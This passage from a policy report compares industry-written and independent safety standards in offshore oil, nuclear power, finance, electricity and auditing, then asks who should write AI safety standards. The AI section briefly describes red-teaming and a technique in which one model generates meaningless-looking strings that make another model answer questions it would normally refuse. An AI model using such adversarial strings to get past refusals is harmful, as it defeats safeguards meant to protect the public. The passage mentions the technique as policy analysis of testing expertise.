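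Standards for how people work were weaker. The third edition of Recommended Practice 75 said only that companies "may" apply human factors standards, which help them design procedures that account for common mistakes. Perhaps companies agree more easily on good equipment, which they all need, than on rules that limit how managers run a rig. Contractors did at least 80% of the work offshore, but the regulator could enforce its safety management rules only against the operators who hired them. The National Academies could not measure whether the risk of another catastrophe had fallen, because the accident data showed no clear trend.

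The government has since started reversing some of its reforms. On 10 July 2026 the Interior Department merged the safety bureau with the bureau that leases out drilling areas (Marine Minerals Administration, *2020-2025 Performance Measures Data Table*, 2026). Democrats and environmentalists objected that the merger undid key reforms made after the disaster (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). In August the department proposed easing safety requirements for Arctic drilling (Anchondo, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*, 2026).

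The government also still relies on the industry's texts. *Offshore Measurement, Safety Standards Updated* (gHale, 2026) reports that in December the merged agency proposed updating its regulations with current industry standards. Replacing outdated editions is sensible, but the quality of the rules will still depend partly on private authors and on whether officials are willing to reject a weak text.

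### Nuclear power: utilities inspect each other

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission said that the government should prescribe strict standards and that the industry should also set and police "its own standards of excellence". That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The federal nuclear regulator, the NRC, enforces the legal minimum, while INPO and the utilities jointly write performance objectives that often exceed it, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). If INPO wrote a weak objective, the NRC's rules would still apply. In offshore oil and gas, API's standard could itself become the legal minimum, and no stricter rule would apply if it were weak.

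The utilities had a lot of influence over INPO. In 2007 its board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member companies, and the board also approved INPO's dues. A council of mostly outside experts could only advise the board. But INPO wrote its objectives without making allowances for any one company's circumstances, such as its labour agreements, so a utility could not easily get an exception.

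In 2010, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people. About a third were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection alone. An inspection took five or six weeks. The team spent two of those weeks at the plant, watching staff operate and maintain it and perform in simulator exercises. By comparison, federal offshore inspections typically last a day or less, according to the National Academies.

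INPO's inspectors moved from plant to plant, so they had less time to grow close to each plant's managers than the NRC's resident inspectors did. Each utility's dues depended on how many reactors it owned, not its grades, so it could not pay more for a lenient inspection. INPO also matched industry salaries, which helped it recruit people who knew as much as those they inspected. Visiting engineers might still go easy on a plant because its staff could later inspect theirs.

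INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10% to 15% received a 3 or 4. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

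The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, could read these grades at INPO's offices and charged lower premiums to plants with better ones. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have risked losing its cover. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member.

### The regulator behind the institute

Peer pressure was not always enough. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but was not satisfied with the company's response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

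INPO had found the problems and helped force out the managers, but the NRC closed the plant. More than three years also passed between INPO's first reports and the change of management, which is a long time if the danger is urgent.

The public cannot easily judge INPO's inspections because the reports are confidential. When INPO finds a problem that the law requires a utility to report, its normal policy is to tell the utility first, and to make sure the NRC learns of it if the utility does not report it. Secrecy may make plant staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether inspectors missed something or softened a grade. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has criticised INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

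### How much credit does INPO deserve?

By INPO's own figures, the plants improved enormously.

| | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 63% at a typical plant | Median above 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant each year | 6 at a typical plant | 0 at most plants |
| Workers' collective radiation dose | High | About one-seventh of the 1980s level |
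| Industrial accident rate | High | About one-seventh of the 1980s level |

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every company that operated a commercial nuclear plant in the US belonged to INPO from the start, so there are no non-members to compare with. During the same period, the NRC was also placing resident inspectors at every plant, and operators were gaining experience.

The figures also differ in how well they measure safety. Fewer emergency shutdowns probably mean that fewer things went wrong. Higher output is weaker evidence, because a plant can raise its output for a while by postponing maintenance. None of the figures directly measures the chance of another meltdown, because there have been too few meltdowns to estimate it from.

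Utilities also had a commercial reason to follow INPO's advice. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces about 5.5 million megawatt-hours a year at 63% of capacity and about 8 million at 91%, which is 44% more electricity to sell. Good maintenance made the plants more profitable as well as safer, so INPO's experience may not carry over to safety measures that only cost money or delay a product.

### Committees with balanced seats

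Many technical standards come from committees that include customers and outside experts as well as manufacturers. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that run such committees. ANSI (2025) says that anyone with a direct and material interest may take part, and that no single interest may dominate. Its traditional test for safety standards is that no interest category holds more than a third of the seats. More than half the members of the European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies, so it would fail this test if they all counted as one category.

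The limit is less strict than it looks. If a committee is unbalanced, the organisation must try to recruit other members, but it does not necessarily have to stop work. It also does not have to check whether one interest dominated the process unless someone with a material interest complains in writing.

Turnout can matter as much as the number of seats each group holds. Suppose a committee has four manufacturers, four users and four independent members. Under a voting rule that ANSI gives as an example, a majority of members must return a ballot, and at least two-thirds of those voting for or against must approve. If all 12 vote, the manufacturers can't block a standard that the other eight support. But if one of those eight abstains, the manufacturers can block it, because seven out of eleven is less than two-thirds. If only seven members return ballots, and two vote against and one abstains,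 the four manufacturers can pass a standard by themselves.

Consumers may have to give up a day's wages to attend. ANSI's 2025 training slides note that some organisations fund consumers' participation. ANSI does not require them to, but it has its own fund to help. Members who lose a vote can appeal, but the organisation only has to hear complaints about procedure, such as a failure to consider a technical objection. It can refuse to hear an appeal that says only that the standard is too weak.

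ANSI's rules also do not exclude lobbyists. According to ISHN, API's standards arm had ANSI accreditation when it took charge of the Center for Offshore Safety.

### A boiler code against a competitor

The best-known abuse of a standards committee involved the interpretation of a standard rather than its wording. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), 46 states had adopted the society's code for boilers and pressure vessels. The code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls too low, because an overheated boiler can explode.

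McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. A smaller rival, Hydrolevel, sold one with a short time delay, so that it would not cut off the fuel every time the bubbling water briefly dipped. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned an inquiry to the society about time delays. James and Hardin helped to draft the letter so that it would draw an unfavourable answer. The society passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. He treated the reply as "unofficial", so the full subcommittee did not have to see it, and a member of the society's staff signed it without checking its accuracy.

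The reply warned that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This was misleading, because a device placed high enough could cut off the fuel in time even with a short delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

Hydrolevel complained in 1972. By then James chaired the subcommittee, which confirmed the intent of the first part of the reply. The main committee told Hydrolevel that the code did not prohibit time delays, but added a warning that James had suggested. Customers remained wary. After a newspaper reported the dispute in 1974, the society investigated and decided that all its officials had acted properly. It did not discover James's part in the original letter, which became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel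 then sued, but before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

The Supreme Court ruled that the society was liable under antitrust law because its officers had acted with its apparent authority, even if they had meant only to help McDonnell & Miller. The majority reasoned that the society was in the best position to prevent such abuses. Three justices dissented, partly because the society answered between 20,000 and 30,000 inquiries a year about this code and might stop answering them. But the society had already begun a better safeguard, which was to publish its interpretations so that competitors and other engineers could spot errors.

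A limit on seats would not have prevented this, because Hardin could answer alone. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), from the American Society of Civil Engineers, defends including people with commercial interests on balanced committees if they disclose those interests and act in good faith. James's position was known, but he concealed his part in writing the question. A 1973 company memo praised his skill at getting code-making bodies to "legislate" in favour of the company's products.

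Antitrust law helped here because the abuse hurt a competitor, which had a reason to sue. A committee that made a safety standard too lax might save every manufacturer money, and then no competitor would have much reason to complain.

### Under what conditions did industry authorship work?

INPO combined shared exposure to accidents, outside enforcement and separation from lobbying, so its record cannot show which of these mattered most. Some failures of self-regulation suggest that outside enforcement is very important. Electric utilities, which had founded INPO, persuaded the government to let them manage coal ash under a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. In finance, the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme from 2004. The commission's chairman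 ended the programme four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed". *Changing Business as Usual* chose these cases as warnings, so they do not show how often voluntary schemes fail.

Shared exposure helps only if companies act on it. Before Three Mile Island, each nuclear utility behaved like an "independent barony", even though an accident at one plant could have harmed them all. After Macondo, a drilling moratorium hurt companies that had nothing to do with the well, but the oil industry did not create a safety body independent of API. The industry's size may have been part of the reason. The Gulf had about 75 operators and more than 1,000 contractors and subcontractors, according to the National Academies, while INPO could fit the heads of all 26 nuclear utilities into one room. Oil companies also used more varied technology and had more secrets to protect from each other. McDonnell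 & Miller had the opposite incentive from the utilities, because it gained customers when people thought its rival's product was unsafe.

A standards body that does not lobby avoids a conflict that API faced. API had to argue in Washington against costly rules, and if it had written a demanding standard, regulators could have made that standard compulsory. INPO does not campaign for nuclear power, so it could write a demanding objective because it had no lobbying position of its own to undermine. Separation from lobbying does not make a standards body independent of its industry, though, since nuclear utilities governed and paid for INPO.

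## What difference does a public regulator or an independent board make?

A public regulator can stop an industry from keeping weak standards, but it may have to wait years while the industry writes better ones. A cold spell in 2011 showed that American power companies needed compulsory rules on protecting power stations from frost, but they had none until 12 years later. An independent board writes the standards instead of the industry, but it is open to pressure from the officials and politicians who appoint it or can overrule it. Both regulators and boards struggle to find people who know the industry well and have no ties to it.

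### FINRA: a private regulator that brokers must join

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), on which Hassabis modelled his proposed AI standards body, is a private corporation that regulates American brokers. Since 1983 Congress has required brokers to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one, according to Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*. A broker that dislikes a FINRA rule therefore cannot leave FINRA and remain a broker.

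FINRA's board has 22 seats: ten for the industry, eleven for the public and one for the chief executive (FINRA). Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors, and three of those seven seats are reserved for small firms (FINRA, *Elections and How they Work*). Governors may serve no more than two consecutive terms (InvestmentNews, *Wendy Lanton, Jim Nagengast elected Finra governors*).

Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a broker, but they are allowed to have had one in the past. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, complains in its *FINRA Governance Review* that many public governors joined the board after long careers in the securities industry, and that few were known mainly as advocates for investors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls this worry "composition drift". If just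 two of the eleven public governors usually sided with the industry, the industry would have 12 of the 22 votes, a majority.

Brokers fund FINRA mainly through compulsory fees on their trading and revenue, so no firm can punish it by withholding money. FINRA (2026) reports that it gave $150 million back to its members in 2025 and earned $222.2 million on its investments. It leaves fines out of its budget so that it has no financial reason to impose them. According to FINRA's 2026 budget summary, its fees in 2025 were close to their lowest share of members' revenue in at least 15 years, which means that its fee income has not kept up with the industry it oversees.

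The SEC has to approve FINRA's rules, which then have the force of law, and it can add to or delete them at any time. In practice it may not review them closely. In August 2026 a federal appeals court criticised the SEC for giving a "boilerplate" refusal to a broker that had asked it to abolish FINRA's arbitration rules, according to *D.C. Panel Says SEC Must Better Explain Denial Of FINRA Rulemaking Petition* (Mealey's, 2026).

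### How much does FINRA enforce?

FINRA investigates its members, brings charges against them and decides the cases through its own hearing officers. A firm can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
| Fines and repaid profits ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 |
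| Compensation to customers ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| People barred from the industry | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |

The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 FINRA disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22% from 552 in 2024. Total sanctions still rose by 77%, to $154 million, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). The firm's totals are lower than FINRA's, probably because FINRA includes minor violations and cases it handles for stock exchanges. Compensation to customers fell by 35%, to about $15 million, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*.

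Through FINRA, the brokerage industry punishes its own members in hundreds of cases a year, so it does more than publish advice. Whether FINRA is strict enough is harder to judge, because fewer cases could mean that brokers are behaving better or that FINRA is looking less hard. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) cites an analysis of the 2025 figures that described "a significant reining-in" of enforcement. Managers of small firms also complain that FINRA picks on them because they can't afford to fight back. If they are right, large firms may have captured part of the system, but small firms might also break the rules more often.

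### The Alpine case

Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, has been trying since 2022 to have FINRA's powers declared unconstitutional. In 2019 FINRA accused it of misusing customers' assets and charging unreasonable fees, including a $5,000 monthly account fee. In March 2022 a FINRA panel permanently barred the firm and ordered it to repay more than $2.3 million. Alpine appealed within FINRA and then sued. In April 2023 FINRA began a fast-track expulsion after finding that Alpine had broken the panel's order more than 35,000 times, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

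Alpine argues that FINRA is unlawful whether it is private or public. If it is private, Congress has handed too much government power to a company without enough supervision. If it is really part of the government, the Constitution requires a public official to appoint its hearing officers, but FINRA appoints them itself.

In November 2024 the appeals court in Washington ruled narrowly for Alpine, finding that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 2 June 2025, and the same day FINRA proposed changing its rules so that the SEC's review would come first. FINRA's internal appeals body also expelled Alpine through its ordinary process, and in July 2025 Alpine asked the SEC to overturn that decision (Alpine Securities, 2025).

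In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of the lawsuit, ruling for FINRA on seven counts and finding that her court had no jurisdiction over the eighth. She held that FINRA is a private body and that the SEC can review virtually everything it does. Alpine's lawyer said the firm would appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers in similar cases, objects that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best" because it relies on the record FINRA has compiled.

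Other judges have had more doubts than Howell. In *Smith v. SEC*, also decided in 2026, an appeals court upheld FINRA's power over a man who owned a brokerage but had never registered himself. The majority added that he "may well have been entitled" to a jury trial but had raised the point too late, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). In July the Washington Legal Foundation's *Kielczewski v. SEC* (2026) asked the Washington appeals court to cancel another FINRA penalty because no public official had appointed the hearing officers. That court may have to answer the question it avoided in 2024, whatever happens in Alpine's case.

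These cases matter to anyone who wants to copy FINRA. A voluntary body can punish members who have agreed to its rules. If membership is compulsory, whether the body survives a court challenge depends on a public agency that can and does review its decisions.

### Electricity: the regulator can't hold the pen

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the power grid. Its predecessor began in 1968, after a large blackout, and relied on peer pressure to make utilities follow voluntary standards. In August 2003 another blackout cut off more than 50 million people in the United States and Canada and cost about $10 billion. Investigators found that breaches of NERC's standards had directly contributed to it. In 2005 Congress made the standards compulsory and put the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in charge of approving them.

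*Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) describes how electric reliability standards are made. A team drawn largely from the industry drafts a standard, and companies and other interested groups comment and vote on it. The draft normally needs a two-thirds majority. It then goes to NERC's independent trustees and on to FERC, which can approve the standard or send it back but cannot change the wording or, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2010) put it, "dictate the specific content." FERC can also order NERC to address a particular problem by a deadline. NERC must then produce a solution, which can differ from the one FERC proposed if it is equally effective.

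By spring 2025, FERC had sent back new or revised standards only three times. It usually approves a flawed standard so that some rule is in force, then orders NERC to improve it. Of the first 107 standards, it approved 83 and ordered changes to 56 of those, with more than 330 instructions. By March 2016 it had issued 819 instructions. In 2006, FERC warned NERC not to submit standards that reflected the "lowest common denominator", a phrase that an industry representative later used about offshore oil standards.

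But an order from FERC did not guarantee a standard. NERC had expected to write most standards within 12 months, but the average was 21.7 months. Companies could also vote down a draft that FERC had ordered. FERC complained that such a draft never reached NERC's trustees and the whole process had to start again. This was why NERC had not fully carried out an order to revise its standard on how much power equipment can safely carry (FERC).

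FERC made NERC change its procedures. Since 2011, NERC's trustees have been able to call a new vote with a 60% threshold, or have someone else prepare a draft, when the industry fails to deliver what FERC has ordered. They first used these powers in 2024. In 2023 NERC also gave up its ANSI accreditation and let drafting teams finish some projects without a final ballot (Morgan Lewis, *FERC Approves Potential Reduction of Stakeholder Input in Reliability Standard Development*, 2023). NERC evidently decided that balanced committees and repeated votes took too much time.

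The grid has become safer in at least one respect. Trees touching power lines helped cause the 2003 blackout, and a compulsory standard now requires companies to keep trees clear of the lines. Tree incidents still occur, but none has set off cascading failures since. Two FERC lawyers, First and Faugust, concede that this could be "sheer luck".

### Twelve years to a rule on frost

The standards on cold weather show how long the process can take.

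| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | Cold weather causes widespread power failures in the Southwest |
| 2013 | NERC drops work on a standard after a committee ranks extreme weather as a low priority |
| 2018 | Another cold spell leads NERC to start again |
| February 2021 | Texas has the largest controlled power cuts in US history, and hundreds of people die |
| June 2021 | NERC sends FERC its first cold-weather standards |
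| August 2021 | FERC approves them |
| February 2023 | FERC approves a stricter second set, but orders changes within 12 months |
| April 2023 | The first set takes effect |
| June 2024 | FERC approves a revised version of the second set and orders more changes |
| January 2025 | NERC's trustees use their special powers to get those changes written |
| September 2025 | FERC approves the third version, which takes effect in October |

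FERC took only about two months to approve the first set. Most of the delay came earlier, when NERC was relying on guidelines and training, which did not persuade everyone. A report found that in 2019, eight years after the failures in the Southwest, a third of the generating companies surveyed still had no plans for winter.

The second set is a good example of what a public regulator adds. The industry had voted for a text that gave companies five years to protect existing power stations, set no deadline for fixing known faults, and let a company exempt itself for technical, commercial or operational reasons. FERC accepted that some exemptions were reasonable, but told NERC to write objective criteria for them and to name someone who would check. But because FERC could not write the replacement itself, more than two and a half years passed before the third version took effect.

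### How accountants lost control of auditing standards

Until 2002, American accountants wrote their own auditing standards through their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. From 1977 the large audit firms also reviewed each other every three years, and no major firm ever failed. A Public Oversight Board supervised these reviews, but the profession funded it and it could not punish anyone.

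Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts, went bankrupt in December 2001. The year before, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Around the time of the bankruptcy, Deloitte finished its review of Andersen and gave the firm a clean report.

The audit firms reviewed each other, as the nuclear utilities did, but no regulator with the power to shut firms down backed up their reviews. The firms also had less to fear from each other's mistakes, because when one lost its reputation, its clients moved to its rivals.

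In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the standards for audits of listed companies, inspects the audit firms and can punish them. The board has five full-time members, only two of whom may be or have been certified public accountants. No member may hold another job or share in an audit firm's profits. The SEC appoints the members and approves the board's rules and budget. Listed companies and brokers pay most of the cost through a compulsory fee, so the audit firms can't cut off the board's funding as they could its predecessor's.

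Changing who wrote the audit standards did not immediately change the standards. In 2003 the PCAOB adopted the profession's existing standards as a temporary measure, and some stayed in place for two decades. It adopted a replacement for the standards on audit firms' quality control only in 2024. Its inspections began much sooner, in 2003.

### Did the inspections improve audits?

Some of the best evidence comes from audit firms that the PCAOB could not inspect. Foreign companies listed in the United States need an audit, but some governments, including China's, refused for years to let the board's inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial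 controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, such as how strictly they enforce company law, so inspections may not explain the whole difference.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' profit announcements after the PCAOB began inspecting their auditors, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Investors can be wrong, but the two studies used different methods and their results both support inspections. No comparable evidence shows that the old reviews by other firms worked.

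The board's own results are harder to use. A PCAOB board member's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* reports that inspectors found fewer serious deficiencies in 2024 and 2025. Audits may have improved, but inspectors decide which audits to examine and what counts as a deficiency, so the rate can also fall because they choose easier cases or become more lenient.

### KPMG gets the inspection list

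In 2015 KPMG, which had been doing badly in inspections, hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. A second employee then moved to KPMG. A third, who was still at the board and hoped for a job at the firm, passed on more lists of audits to be inspected.

KPMG staff reviewed the audits on the lists again and in some cases changed the records after the firm had signed its opinion. The scheme ended in early 2017, when a KPMG partner learned that one of her audits was on a list and reported it. The firm told the regulators and dismissed several senior people. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the lists and over cheating by its auditors in training exams.

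The board was formally independent of KPMG, but its staff knew that the firms they inspected could offer them good jobs. A cooling-off period would have prevented staff from moving directly to those firms. It would not have stopped current staff from leaking a list, so the board also needed to limit who could see the full plan. Choosing some of the audits at the last moment would also help.

The case is also evidence that KPMG took the inspections seriously. Partners would have been unlikely to risk their careers to learn in advance which audits would be inspected if a bad result had no consequences for the firm.

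### A new board in 2026

Staggered terms do little to prevent a new government from replacing a board all at once if the appointer can dismiss members before their terms end. The PCAOB's members serve staggered terms, but in 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could remove them without proving misconduct. The SEC removed much of the board in 2021, after a change of administration, and replaced four of the five members in early 2026, after another.

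The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from EY, one of the largest firms the board inspects. One of the other new members received a term that ran only until October 2026, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* (2026). Logothetis took office on 10 February with two of these members (*New PCAOB Chair and Board Members Sworn In*, 2026).

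The SEC also cut the board's budget by 9%, to $362 million. This included cuts of $6 million to inspections and $4 million to enforcement, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *'A New Day at the PCAOB'*. The chair's pay fell by 52%, to about $323,000, and other members' pay by 42%, to about $317,000, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*. The old salaries were high partly to attract people from private accounting firms. SEC chairman Paul Atkins defended the cuts as fiscal discipline and a check on the board's "considerable authority" over those firms, CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026) reports.

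Lower pay won't necessarily harm the board, since $317,000 is still a good salary. But the board may come to rely more on people who are already wealthy from a career in auditing or who expect to return to one.

In April Logothetis said that inspectors should use the audit firms' internal assessments to find the riskiest audits. This might allow the board to inspect more of those audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). The board would also rely more on information from the firms it inspects, so inspectors should keep choosing some audits at random to check whether the firms assess their audits honestly.

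### Accounting standards and the pressure of 2009

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) decides what companies must report in their accounts, while the PCAOB decides how auditors must check them. FASB replaced a board of part-time members in 1973. Its seven members work full-time and must cut ties with their former employers before they start. They serve five-year terms and can be reappointed once. A separate foundation chooses them. Since the 2002 act, a compulsory fee on listed companies has paid for most of the board's work. The SEC has the legal power to set accounting standards itself, but accepts FASB's as authoritative.

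These protections make it hard for a company to influence a member with a job or a fee, but in 2009 the banks found another way. Accounting rules required them to report many of their mortgage investments at market value, and market prices had collapsed. The banks argued that the prices reflected panic and made them look weaker than they were.

On 12 March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman, Robert Herz, to change the rules within weeks or Congress would do it. The board published proposals within days and allowed about two weeks for comments. On 2 April it voted to let banks rely more on their own estimates and keep some losses out of reported earnings. The change on losses passed three to two, as the board had only five members at the time.

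The banks may have had a point, because economists still disagree about how much market-value accounting worsened the crisis. But the board would normally have taken much longer to decide. For example, it first proposed new rules on loan losses in 2010 and finished them in 2016, and the largest companies began using them in 2020. Although the board was independent of the industry, the industry still influenced it through Congress.

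### How the four bodies compare

| | Speed | Expertise | Funding | Industry pressure | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Can propose a rule quickly, but needs SEC approval | Its own staff and governors from the industry | Mostly compulsory fees from brokers | High, because brokers hold ten of the 22 board seats | Mostly indirect, through the SEC |
| NERC | Slow, at nearly two years for an average early standard | Engineers from power companies | Charges that electricity users ultimately pay | High, because companies draft the standards and vote on them | Mostly indirect, through FERC |
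| PCAOB | Slow to replace standards, but inspects the largest firms every year | Full-time staff, many from audit firms | Compulsory fees from listed companies and brokers | Moderate, mainly through future jobs | High, because the SEC can dismiss members and cut the budget |
| FASB | Usually years, but three weeks under threat from Congress | Full-time specialists | Mostly compulsory fees from listed companies | Low on individual members, higher through Congress | High when Congress threatens to step in |

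The pressure ratings are judgements, because nobody has measured all four bodies in the same way. Funding is the easiest part to get right. All four have compulsory sources of income, so no single company can threaten to stop paying. Compulsory funding does not protect a board from whoever approves its budget, as the PCAOB's experience shows.

Speed seems to depend less on who writes a standard than on whether somebody can impose a deadline. FASB is independent and NERC belongs largely to its industry, but both usually took years to write a standard and moved faster when ordered to. A deadline can also produce a worse standard if the person who sets it wants a particular answer. FERC had to explain its orders in public and defend them in court if companies challenged them, but the House subcommittee didn't have to do either.

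Writing for CEPA, a think tank, Christopher Covino recommends the electricity system as a model for AI, although he notes that it developed over decades. NERC's pace would be a serious problem for AI, because models change much faster. The SEC's power to amend FINRA's rules would suit a fast-moving industry better, because a regulator with that power can fix a weak rule without waiting for the industry to vote again. But the regulator would need its own experts to write the amendment, while FERC can leave most of that work to NERC because it can only send a standard back.

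## Should AI companies or independent bodies write the standards?

AI companies should probably draft the technical parts of safety standards, such as how to run a test, but an independent body should decide how much danger is acceptable. Companies know their models best and can revise a test quickly, but they make money from releasing the models. Few people now argue that companies should write all the standards without oversight. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had long wanted to leave AI regulation to industry, but in 2024 he called for a market of companies that test AI, according to Hadfield and Clark. Most serious proposals split the work but differ on who should do which part.

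### What would companies bring?

The best argument for letting AI companies write the standards is their knowledge. They developed much of today's safety testing, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce something harmful. Some of this testing is highly technical. For example, researchers can train one model to produce strings of apparently meaningless characters that get another model to answer questions it would normally refuse. A committee that didn't know about this technique might write a test that a dangerous model could pass.

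Hadfield and Clark accept that companies have this expertise, but object to letting company managers decide what it should achieve, which they call a democratic deficit. One of their examples is an international technical report that offers statistical measures of bias in AI. Judges and juries decide whether an employer has discriminated unlawfully, under laws that voters can change, and statistics are only part of the evidence. Similarly, an engineer can estimate how much a model helps a novice make a toxin, but has no special authority to say how much help the public should tolerate.

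Companies can also revise a standard faster than a committee can. But being close to the technology does not guarantee that a company will foresee a new danger. Manheim and colleagues give the example of AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that combined several copies of a text-only model to carry out multi-step plans. OpenAI monitored its models continuously, but its evaluations had not suggested that people would use GPT-3.5 in this way. Outsiders may well have missed it too, so the example weakens the case for having companies write the standards but does not show that anyone else would do better.

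A company is also more likely to follow rules it helped write. This matters a lot while standards are voluntary, which is why the drafters of the EU code needed developers' support. But a law can compel companies to comply, or offer them something in return, such as protection from lawsuits. A company's willingness to accept a rule can also be a bad sign, because companies most readily accept rules that require nothing they don't already do.

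### Why not leave it to them?

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) gives several reasons why developers are likely to take too little care. They are competing for a market that could be worth trillions of dollars. A company that funds safety research bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its rivals. The company most willing to race ahead is also likely to underestimate the danger most, so if companies write the standards, the most optimistic developer might write the rules for the most advanced model.

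The usual reply is that developers need a good reputation. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects them to rely on it heavily when they sell AI to large businesses. A disaster at one developer could also damage all the others, as nuclear utilities realised after Three Mile Island. But Trout points out that each company would still prefer to leave the caution to its rivals.

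Rules that companies write together often require only what all of them already do, as happened in offshore oil. Such rules can still bring the most careless company up to the level of the rest, but they do little about a danger that every company handles badly.

Large companies can also use standards to burden smaller rivals. If a compulsory biological test cost $5 million, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on the test, while one with $100 million would spend 5%. The large developer might therefore support the test for reasons unrelated to safety. Ball thinks this danger is smaller than it looks, because in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors.

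Finally, a company that writes a rule may also be the only one enforcing it. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024 and later founded a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits, said of AI companies, "They kind of write their own rules," according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Brundage expects some pressure from business customers, who may demand audits before they buy. But a bank that wants a model to answer customers' questions has little reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a terrorist. Weak enforcement is the easiest of these problems to fix without changing who writes the rules, since a state can penalise a company for breaking rules the company wrote itself, as Illinois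 now can.

### How do AI companies influence policy?

In early 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Experts said that companies influenced policy by setting the agenda (15 interviews), through direct advocacy (13) and by influencing academics (10). Most experts worried that industry would get weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that kept out competitors. Most also thought that companies had not yet captured American AI policy. The interviews took place before California, New York or Illinois had passed its law.

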